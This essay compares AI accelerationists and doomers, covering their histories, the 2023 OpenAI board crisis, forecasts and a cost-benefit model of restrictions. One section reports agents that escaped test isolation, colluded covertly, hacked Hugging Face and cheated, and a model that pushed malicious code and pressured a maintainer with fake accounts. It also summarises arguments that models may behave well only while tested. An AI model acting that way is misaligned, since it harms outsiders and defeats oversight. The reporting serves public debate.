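# Can AI accelerationists and AI doomers find common ground on policy?

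## Who are the accelerationists and the doomers?

AI accelerationists want companies to develop and spread artificial intelligence quickly, with few legal restraints. AI doomers think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity, and they want policy to put that risk first. The two camps formed in and around Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, and by 2026 their dispute had reached the White House. Both camps are informal, and views within each vary so much that some people have more in common with someone in the other camp than with the most extreme people in their own.

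"Doomer" started as an insult, often used alongside "decel", short for decelerationist, and many people given the label reject it. A few have adopted it. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, wrote in an August 2023 tweet, reproduced by Dazed, that a doomer could also be "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. (E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is the online movement for unrestricted technological progress.) Someone can want new reactors and new drugs as fast as possible and still make an exception for human-level AI.

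### The accelerationists

The e/acc movement began on Twitter as part joke and part philosophy. A pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, and the replies ranged from approval to bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name e/acc plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Some effective altruists had come to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the most important ways to do so.

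In a public audio conversation on Twitter in early 2023, Verdon recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit" (informal transcript, diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). His co-founder, who goes by bayeslord, gave a more serious motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a paper in 2019 on how a single dangerous invention might wreck civilisation, and bayeslord took its remedy to be worldwide surveillance under a world government, though bayeslord admitted this was a very loose paraphrase. Fear of central control was therefore part of e/acc from the start, alongside enthusiasm for growth.

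The doctrine came two months after the first tweet. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, and treats life, intelligence and capitalism as results. Its policy argument relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. If firms and technologies behave like organisms, then a regulator who narrows the range of what people may try also slows improvement. The argument depends heavily on that comparison. Fitness in Fisher's sense is success at leaving descendants, and a product or an AI system could have plenty of that without being any good for people. Jezos more or less accepts this point, since he and bayeslord profess no particular loyalty to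 biological life in the notes and look forward to intelligence moving into other materials.

Most accelerationists would not go that far. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the 2023 conversation as an "un-ironic accelerationist" who blamed slow growth since the 1970s for much of what is wrong with politics. He asked whether that counted as e/acc, and Verdon said it did. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He listed "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for a long campaign of demoralisation. The Jezos and bayeslord accounts come first on his list of "patron saints". But in the future he wants, machines work for humans, and there are billions more humans. His list of enemies also includes monopolies,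 cartels and regulatory capture (firms shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage), which plenty of people he would call decels also dislike.

Then there are the advocates of open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer who releases them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. In the 2023 conversation a speaker called Amjad welcomed a leak of one model's weights onto a file-sharing network and wanted more of the same. People in this wing worry most about a few companies holding the technology. They share the investors' dislike of licences and gatekeepers, but what they want is for models to spread, which isn't quite the same as wanting the next frontier model sooner. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.)

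Officials who want the United States to outpace China form the accelerationist wing with the most direct power. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump made his AI and crypto czar, is the best known. Andreessen makes a version of their case in his manifesto, where he claims that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Many officials and investors also favour preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, so that companies need not follow different rules in each state. This wing is in some tension with the e/acc founders, because a government that treats AI as a contest between nations has reasons to direct the industry, and Verdon rejects top-down direction on principle in his notes.

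### The doomers

Doomers share a fear of losing control of AI, meaning that AI systems would act against human wishes and people could no longer correct or stop them. They usually have in mind superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

People at one end of the debate want nobody to build superintelligence. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. PauseAI, a protest group, campaigns for a halt by international treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and a founder of MIRI, wrote in Time in March 2023 that enforcement might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions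 of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted the line within days, and opponents have held it against the whole camp since.

People at the other end would let development continue if companies test their models for dangerous abilities and disclose what they find. Some of them work in politics. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a campaign-spending group) that backs candidates and causes in favour of AI guardrails. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) asked Washington and Beijing to treat safety as a shared priority. An accelerationist would probably call both Hyams and Yudkowsky doomers, even though Hyams wants guardrails on AI development and Yudkowsky wants to ban it.

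The word "pause" adds to the confusion, because it can mean a halt or only a deliberate slowing, by one company, one country or many countries together. The best-known request for one was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also recommended independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request covered a very small number of projects, not all AI research or the use of systems already on sale.

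More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Semafor noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. No laboratory paused. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the letter lacked technical nuance, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others thought it focused on science fiction rather than on harms already under way.

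The list of signatories is hard to reconcile with the idea of two opposing camps. It includes Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, a company known for releasing open-weight models. It also includes Gary Marcus, a psychologist better known for arguing that the industry oversells its products than for fearing superintelligence.

### The firing at OpenAI

Whereas the letter let people choose their own camp, the events of November 2023 led onlookers to assign people to camps. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023), four of the six directors fired him on a video call: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the company's president and Altman's ally, was not on the call.

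The board's reasons are much less clear. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* reported that its stated complaint was a lack of "consistent candor". A day after the firing, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to disagreement over how fast to turn the technology into products, but cautioned that no outsider yet knew the full story. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* reported rumours about Altman's side projects as well as about safety. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* cited the journalist Kara Swisher, who saw a split between the profit-making and non-profit sides of the organisation.

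People who already thought in terms of doomers and accelerationists saw support for that view in Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. A post in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a thread on the movement's forum, observed that two of the four remaining directors had ties to it. The board then picked Emmett Shear, the self-described doomer, as interim chief executive. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* said the weekend had made Silicon Valley aware of a "bizarre class of people", though it conceded that the label did not fit every director. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* presented the affair to general readers as a contest between doomers and accelerationists.

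The evidence for that reading is thin, consisting of two people's backgrounds and one appointment. Sutskever's actions also don't fit it well. Many took him for the leader of the coup, but within days he had expressed regret and signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Altman was back in the job within a week. The dispute about honesty could also have been about safety, if the directors thought they couldn't oversee a dangerous technology through someone they didn't trust, but the board did not say so at the time. The story still stuck. It introduced the phrase "effective accelerationism" to people who had never heard it, and it left many accelerationists believing that their opponents would wreck a company to slow it down.

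### Those who belong to neither camp

Several important groups don't fit this picture. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed three sides: doomers, "boosters" (roughly the accelerationists) and "realists", who worry about what powerful people will do with AI. The post's realists include Gebru and the scholars Kate Crawford and Melanie Mitchell. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also includes people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfake generators already cause. Some of these critics see the dispute as one between closely related groups. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both effective altruism and e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses.

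In this three-way scheme, two sides agree against the third on most questions. Doomers and realists both think under-regulation is the greater danger. Realists and boosters both think worrying about extinction is a distraction. Doomers and boosters both think AI is advancing very fast and that systems with general human-level ability could arrive soon. That last agreement is the one that matters for a deal between doomers and boosters, but it is about a forecast and doesn't yet commit either side to a policy.

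A commenter on the same post pointed out that it leaves out an important group, the people who run the leading AI companies. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned publicly that the technology they are building could be catastrophic. The commenter suggested that Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about how hard the danger is to fix. That seems right but incomplete, since company heads also have commercial reasons to think the problem can be solved. Each camp tends to place these companies in the other. Accelerationists suspect the warnings are a bid for rules that would shut out competitors, and doomers point to how much the companies spend on AI.

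Finally, some scholars think AI is important but expect it to change society slowly. The LessWrong discussion places the economist Robin Hanson near this group, describing him as someone who thinks AI will eventually matter enormously but will have smaller near-term effects than either accelerationists or doomers predict. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops the view more fully. It argues that AI's effects are limited by how fast people and institutions can adopt new tools. People who hold this view see little reason to pause AI development and only slightly more reason to race.

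### The camps in late 2026

The e/acc label seems to have faded, but the position behind it gained ground in Washington after Trump's election victory in November 2024, which many technology investors welcomed as a chance to loosen rules. The doomers drew their largest burst of public attention later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned in a thread that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all run AI laboratories, endorsed finding ways of "pacing" frontier development, citing concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. More than 1,000 laboratory employees had backed the same idea in July.

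The backlash came quickly. Johnston, a critic of it, collected over 10,000 tweets and found that much of the hostile posting came from accounts linked to a16z, industry-funded political groups and the White House. Keyword searches like this can show who was most vocal, but they are weak evidence of coordination, and Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Hyams wrote that Trump was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House in the last full week of September to discuss AI policy, together with the heads of the largest AI companies.

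## What does each side fear?

Accelerationists fear that governments will hold back a technology that could save lives, and that the controls will remain after the panic that prompted them has passed. Doomers fear that a company will build an AI system that nobody can stop. Both camps have explained their reasons at length in writing, so readers can treat each fear as an argument and look for its weakest premise.

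### What accelerationists fear

Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known version of the accelerationist case, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay describes AI as a computer program that people own and control, and calls its spread a moral obligation (Andreessen, 2023). His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. His firm, a16z, evidently still stands by the case. In 2026, months before the public learned what some AI agents did that summer, it reissued The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation in which Andreessen argues for open markets over regulation and says fears of extinction are misplaced.

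On this view, delay could kill people. In the manifesto, Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and he calls deaths that result from delaying AI "a form of murder". If he is right about what AI could fix, a rule that slows AI by a year would also postpone those fixes, perhaps by about as long, and people would die in the meantime who could have been saved.

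Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives AI might end. The point about medicine has some force, since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a halt to only a few very large training projects. But the largest models are general-purpose, and if they turn out to be the ones that find cures, pausing them would delay medicine. A doomer probably has to accept that a long pause would lead to deaths and argue that it is worth it. The question about lives AI might end is harder for Andreessen, because his charge of "murder" counts only the deaths caused by slowing AI.

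Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favourite precedent. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States ended up with about a hundred reactors. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly, that regulators should restrain a technology until its makers show it is safe. The argument is that fear of a rare disaster produced strict rules, the rules stayed in place as evidence of safety built up, and people kept burning dirtier fuels that killed far more people. Andreessen expects AI rules to follow the same pattern.

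Some of this history is shaky. Andreessen says that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Regulation also raised costs, though scholars still dispute how much it was to blame. The safety comparison is sounder, because coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity.

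A doomer can support new reactors, as Emmett Shear seems to, and still reject the comparison with AI. A meltdown at worst ruins a region, and engineers learn from it, whereas doomers think the worst AI accident would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The nuclear precedent also suggests that people can undo a bad rule, though slowly. By March 2024, half a century after Nixon's plan, Andreessen was discussing growing support for nuclear power with the economist Tyler Cowen in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024).

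Andreessen's next fear is regulatory capture, and here he borrows a model from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle published it in 1983, using laws in the American South that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers supported them because closing the legal shops brought them customers. A politician could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons. Andreessen moves the example to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI in roughly these steps:

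1. Sincere believers in AI catastrophe, the "Baptists", create public demand for rules.
2. The heads of large AI companies, the "bootleggers", see that the rules would hurt startups and open-source developers more than themselves, so they join the call.
3. The bootleggers are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive, so the bootleggers get the rules they want.
4. The country ends up with a government-protected cartel, and the believers don't get the safety they asked for.

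His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Supporters said it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and Andreessen points out that those banks are now much larger. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) extended the complaint to technology in general. They wrote that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" and that bad government policy had become the main threat to startups.

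The model helps explain why a rule passes and whom it favours. It can't show whether the danger is real, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists may sometimes be right. Dodd-Frank is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a bank can grow while the law makes it less likely to fail. The strongest support for Andreessen would be evidence that big AI companies lobby for strict rules that only they can meet, but that evidence is mixed. Several company heads have asked for regulation in general terms, but OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024.

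Enforcement worries accelerationists for a different reason. Andreessen argues that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published papers, so a government would have to monitor every computer to stop it. He thinks that would take so much oppression that no society would be left to protect. He also expects any power over AI to grow, just as he says narrow limits on social media posts led to ever wider censorship. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because it will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that the people worried about extinction are mostly not the people who want speech codes.

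In *Today might be my last birthday*, a supporter of a halt responds to the fear of surveillance by arguing that the AI supply chain has many chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A government that tracked the chips could restrict the largest training runs without looking at anyone's laptop. This seems right for the next frontier models, but tracking chips would not restrict models whose weights are already public. It would also get harder over time, because as developers learn to train equally good models on less hardware, inspectors would have to watch smaller sites. Andreessen's worry is therefore a stronger objection to a ban lasting decades than to a short pause.

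Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China comes to dominate it. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and plans to export that system through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and consumer apps. He fears that China's version will spread if the West slows down and China doesn't. He proposes that the West adopt Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose."

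This is a good argument against one country slowing down alone, but it applies much less to an agreement that binds both countries, which is what PauseAI and MIRI want. Each government would still need some way to check that the other was complying. Doomers also argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the United States doesn't win by building one first.

### What doomers fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the starkest doomer case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Combined with what laboratory staff have written since, it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

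1. Developers cannot specify what a trained AI system will pursue, and cannot reliably check it afterwards.
2. The more capable the system, the harder it is for people to reverse a mistake.
3. Once AI systems do the work of improving AI, people will have little time to react.
4. Competition punishes any company or country that slows down to deal with this.
5. **Thus:** somebody will probably build a superintelligence that people can neither trust nor stop.

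Yudkowsky and Soares claim without qualification that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if any group built it using "anything remotely like current techniques", according to their thesis as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Kraus (2025) was less sure in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus also recalled an ostensible April Fools' post from 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

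The claim about specification starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts an enormous number of weights until the outputs score well, rather than writing goals into the model directly. Nobody can yet tell from the weights what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and left their descendants with a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Likewise, a model may acquire drives that match its developers' wishes during training but conflict with them later. Testing is a limited safeguard, because a capable system could recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

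In 2023 Andreessen replied that AI "doesn't want" anything and will no more come alive than a toaster, but this misses the argument, which requires only a system that reliably steers towards some result. A better reply is that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and feedback, and may pick up something close enough to human values. Machines built in one country usually work in another, so the doomer has to explain why an AI's good behaviour would fail to carry over to new settings. The comparison with evolution shows only that it might fail.

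Events in 2026 gave both sides something better than analogies. In a review of the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to AI agents that had left their test environments. (So8res is Soares's username, and agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.)

The best-documented case involved OpenAI, which was testing thousands of agents on computers without internet access, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that about 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. In July they hacked Hugging Face, a company that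 hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. In three, an agent thought of warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

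The other case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs cybersecurity tests on new models. AISI (2026) found that models in its July tests had acted against real, uninvolved people. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm. Abdullahi (2026) counted 19 such unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents, and noted that the tests were permissive and involved real external systems. The set-up was therefore partly responsible.

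Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, called the Hugging Face hack "exactly what has been predicted". He wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as too on the nose. In 2023, Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the doomers had. The hack is a partial answer, because they expected capable systems to do things their developers never sanctioned, and that happened. The hack also makes "controlled by people" hard to defend as a plain description of AI.

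The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Much of that looks like overzealous pursuit of a good score, and people eventually found out. Doomers expect weak systems to get caught, but so do people who think ordinary engineering will fix these failures.

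A lot depends on whether people will always be able to recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a sharp line between the time before an AI system could defeat humanity and the time after. In their view, engineers can test their methods only before that line, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. Most engineering has never had to meet that standard. When early rockets blew up, for example, their builders could study the wreckage.

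In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but disputes this step. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only a few vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. He argues that intelligence isn't the only bottleneck. The smarter player wins at chess, but a worldwide attack also requires hauling material across the globe, and preparing one without detection is very hard. This is a strong objection to extinction within a few years. It is a weaker objection to loss of control, since an AI system might become impossible to shut down because people depended on it, long before it could replace human industry.

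Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to find out who is right. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, if nobody intervenes. Jurkovic concludes that, in many of the scenarios where the leading company hasn't solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. (Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably as people intend.)

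Sceptics can point to a poor record of prediction. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari added, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The newer forecasts also have a firmer basis, because Jurkovic starts from METR's assessment of how far AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. It is still uncertain how long that acceleration can continue before researchers run short of chips or time for experiments.

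The claim about competition draws on testimony from inside the companies. *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought its safety efforts were sincere but that competition made real restraint difficult without wider coordination. Because few customers want an agent that hacks other companies, the market gives a company a reason to fix the failures customers can see, but much less reason to delay a model that seems to behave well. Accelerationists are also poorly placed to reject the premise that whoever slows down alone loses to whoever doesn't, because their argument about China depends on it.

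### Losses that nobody could reverse

Doomers fear extinction, which is permanent, and losing control to an AI more capable than any human, which is permanent for practical purposes. The outcomes accelerationists fear vary in how reversible they are. Deaths for want of a cure are permanent. A captured market can last for decades, but governments have broken up monopolies before. A surveillance state that uses AI to monitor people might be much harder to remove than past dictatorships, because it would need fewer people to stay loyal. Chinese dominance, which Andreessen fears, could also be hard to reverse, because China's government could gain a lead that nobody else could later close.

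Andreessen wants to throw out the precautionary principle "with extreme prejudice", but he reasons in much the same way about China and world government. He argues that either outcome would be so bad and so lasting that the West must not risk it, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Doomers who think an unproven but permanent catastrophe can justify drastic controls must also accept, as a reason against those controls, that they might lead to permanent tyranny.

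### What each side says about the other's motives

Andreessen makes three charges against doomers, the first of which is vanity. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and advises readers to watch what AI developers do instead of what they say. This is a reasonable suspicion about company heads who warn of catastrophe while building the technology they warn about, but it doesn't fit MIRI, which isn't building it.

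Critics on the left make a related charge. The technology writer Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI products and distracts from ordinary harms, as Wennerberg (2026) recounts in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Wennerberg takes no position on the predictions but presumes that the safety researchers mean what they say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, estimated a chance of maybe 20% that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war.

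Some people were similarly suspicious of Coxon. Osterhout (2026) reported in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that some readers thought the resignation thread was a marketing ploy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". But the thread described three years of research across OpenAI and Anthropic, so inexperience is a weak explanation for Coxon's certainty.

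Andreessen also says that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a former AI grantmaker, did write that cash and prestige were pouring into the field. When the reviewer asked MIRI why it deserved a grant more than rivals with Harvard graduates or a celebrity scientist, MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". A group that cared mainly about money might have found a smoother pitch, though this answer was still a pitch for funding. Either way, being paid to study a danger is poor evidence that the danger is imaginary.

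Finally, Andreessen charges that AI risk has become an apocalypse cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI terms into it. Some of it fits, including the predicted dates that passed without the event. But the definition fits his own side about as well. His manifesto names patron saints, and the Genetic Literacy Project called it "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto because so many of its sentences begin "We believe".

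Critics of the accelerationists mostly talk about money. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, surveyed 18 of a16z's investments, and Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, argued that the firm would profit from the weak rules it lobbies for. One of the 18 is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z in October 2025 and runs thousands of phones that post AI-generated advertising from fake accounts. Others include a site hosting deepfake models of real women and companion apps that Johnston links to suicide. The firm did not respond to Johnston's request for comment.

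Johnston chose these companies as the most notorious in the portfolio, so they are poor evidence of what a typical a16z investment looks like, and most of the harms concern consumer protection more than superintelligence. Still, the investments give the firm a financial stake in how strictly governments regulate AI, which would make its partners bootleggers by the standard Andreessen applies to salaried safety researchers.

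## Is the disagreement about facts or about values?

If everyone in both camps means what they say, they might want the same things but expect different results, in which case better evidence should bring them closer. Evidence wouldn't help much if they expect the same results but want different things.

In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, treats the dispute as mostly about what will happen. She compares it to a childhood struggle with her little brother, who kept taking off his seatbelt in the car while she kept putting it back on. Then an oncoming van hit them. He had lost the struggle over the belt, but he stayed in his seat and grew up. Grace thinks AI is similar for most people, because they would all benefit from a great future and from staying alive, so a camp that wins the political fight but is wrong about the danger still loses. She includes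 her own side, the people worried about AI, who would lose along with everyone else if governments scrapped AI over a danger that wasn't real.

### What the camps expect

The camps differ over how powerful AI will soon be, how likely people are to lose control of it, and what the world would lose by moving too fast or too slowly.

Accelerationists also disagree among themselves about how powerful AI will become. Some expect an ordinary technology, useful in the way electricity or the internet was, while others expect superintelligence and look forward to it. Marc Andreessen is hard to place. He has compared AI to a toaster, yet Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* puts him among the boosters who accept that human-level AI is possible and expect a golden age from it. The two groups can oppose the same bill for nearly opposite reasons. Those who expect ordinary technology think doomers fear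 a danger that doesn't exist, while those who expect superintelligence think doomers want to forbid the best thing that has ever happened.

People who expect superintelligence have a harder time dismissing the danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economics paper, points out that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same scenarios where it raises living standards most. Matthew Barnett, an accelerationist, agrees, and wrote in a discussion under *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) that general-purpose agents are risky precisely because they are useful.

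Estimates of the danger differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study of 22 forecasters and subject experts. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Part of this gap is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

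### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A small model shows how these beliefs combine. A restriction on AI is worth having when

p × r × V > c + q × V

- p is the chance of catastrophe without the restriction.
- r is the share of that chance that the restriction removes.
- V is the number of years of benefit at stake.
- c is the number of years of benefit that people lose to the delay.
- q is the chance that the restriction becomes permanent.

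The left side is the restriction's average benefit, and the right side is the loss it causes. Suppose V is 50 and a one-year delay removes 10% of the risk. The left side is then 5p and the right side is 1, so the delay breaks even when p is 20%. If there is also a 2% chance that the delay never ends, the loss grows by another year (2% of 50), and the delay does more harm than good when p is 20%.

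A measure that causes a much shorter delay can be worthwhile at a much lower risk. If the delay is one day (0.003 years) and has no chance of becoming permanent, and the measure removes 1% of the risk, then at p = 1% it saves 0.005 years, which is more than the 0.003 years lost to the delay.

| Restriction (V = 50) | Share of risk removed (r) | Chance of permanence (q) | Worth having if p is above |
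|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 10% | 0 | 20% |
| One-year delay | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| Two-year pause | 50% | 0 | 8% |
| Two-year pause | 50% | 2% | 12% |
| One-day measure | 1% | 0 | 0.6% |
| One-day measure | 1% | 0.1% | about 11% |

The doomer fears an outcome with probability p, and the accelerationist fears one with probability q. Either probability may be small, but both outcomes would mean losing everything at stake.

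The bottom row helps explain why accelerationists fight rules that impose almost no burden. If such a rule has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing into a permanent ban, the risk needed to justify it rises nearly twentyfold. The disagreement over such rules is therefore mostly about whether they can grow.

In the model, people with identical values can also favour opposite policies just because they disagree about facts. At the worried forecasters' estimate of 20%, the one-year delay preserves as much benefit as it gives up. At the sceptics' 0.12%, it preserves about two days' worth of benefits and gives up a year's worth.

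The model leaves out a lot, though. It treats extinction and a permanent ban as equal losses, but people would still be alive after a ban, so someone who thinks life without superintelligence is pretty good should put a larger number on the left. It also leaves out other countries. If a restriction only drives the work to less careful developers, it increases the risk, and r is negative. And people might learn what p is during a delay, which would be worth something even if the risk didn't fall.

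Consent is missing as well. In a comment on Grace's post, David Patterson imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200. The girl's life expectancy goes up, but almost any parent would be furious. Patterson feels the same way about accelerationists.

### How big a gamble is acceptable?

The model also counts years as if nobody minded risk. Stanford economist Charles Jones considers what happens when people do. He compares never using AI with a scenario in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. He then calculates the largest chance a society should accept.

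The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this log utility), the cutoff is around 35%. With more risk aversion, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the cutoff drops to 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how risk-averse people are. Even infinite consumption would raise these figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

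Longer lives change the answer much more than money does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the cutoffs for risk-averse people rise to between 25% and 30%. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", so the ceiling doesn't limit the gain. This suggests that accelerationists have a far better argument when they promise cures than when they promise growth.

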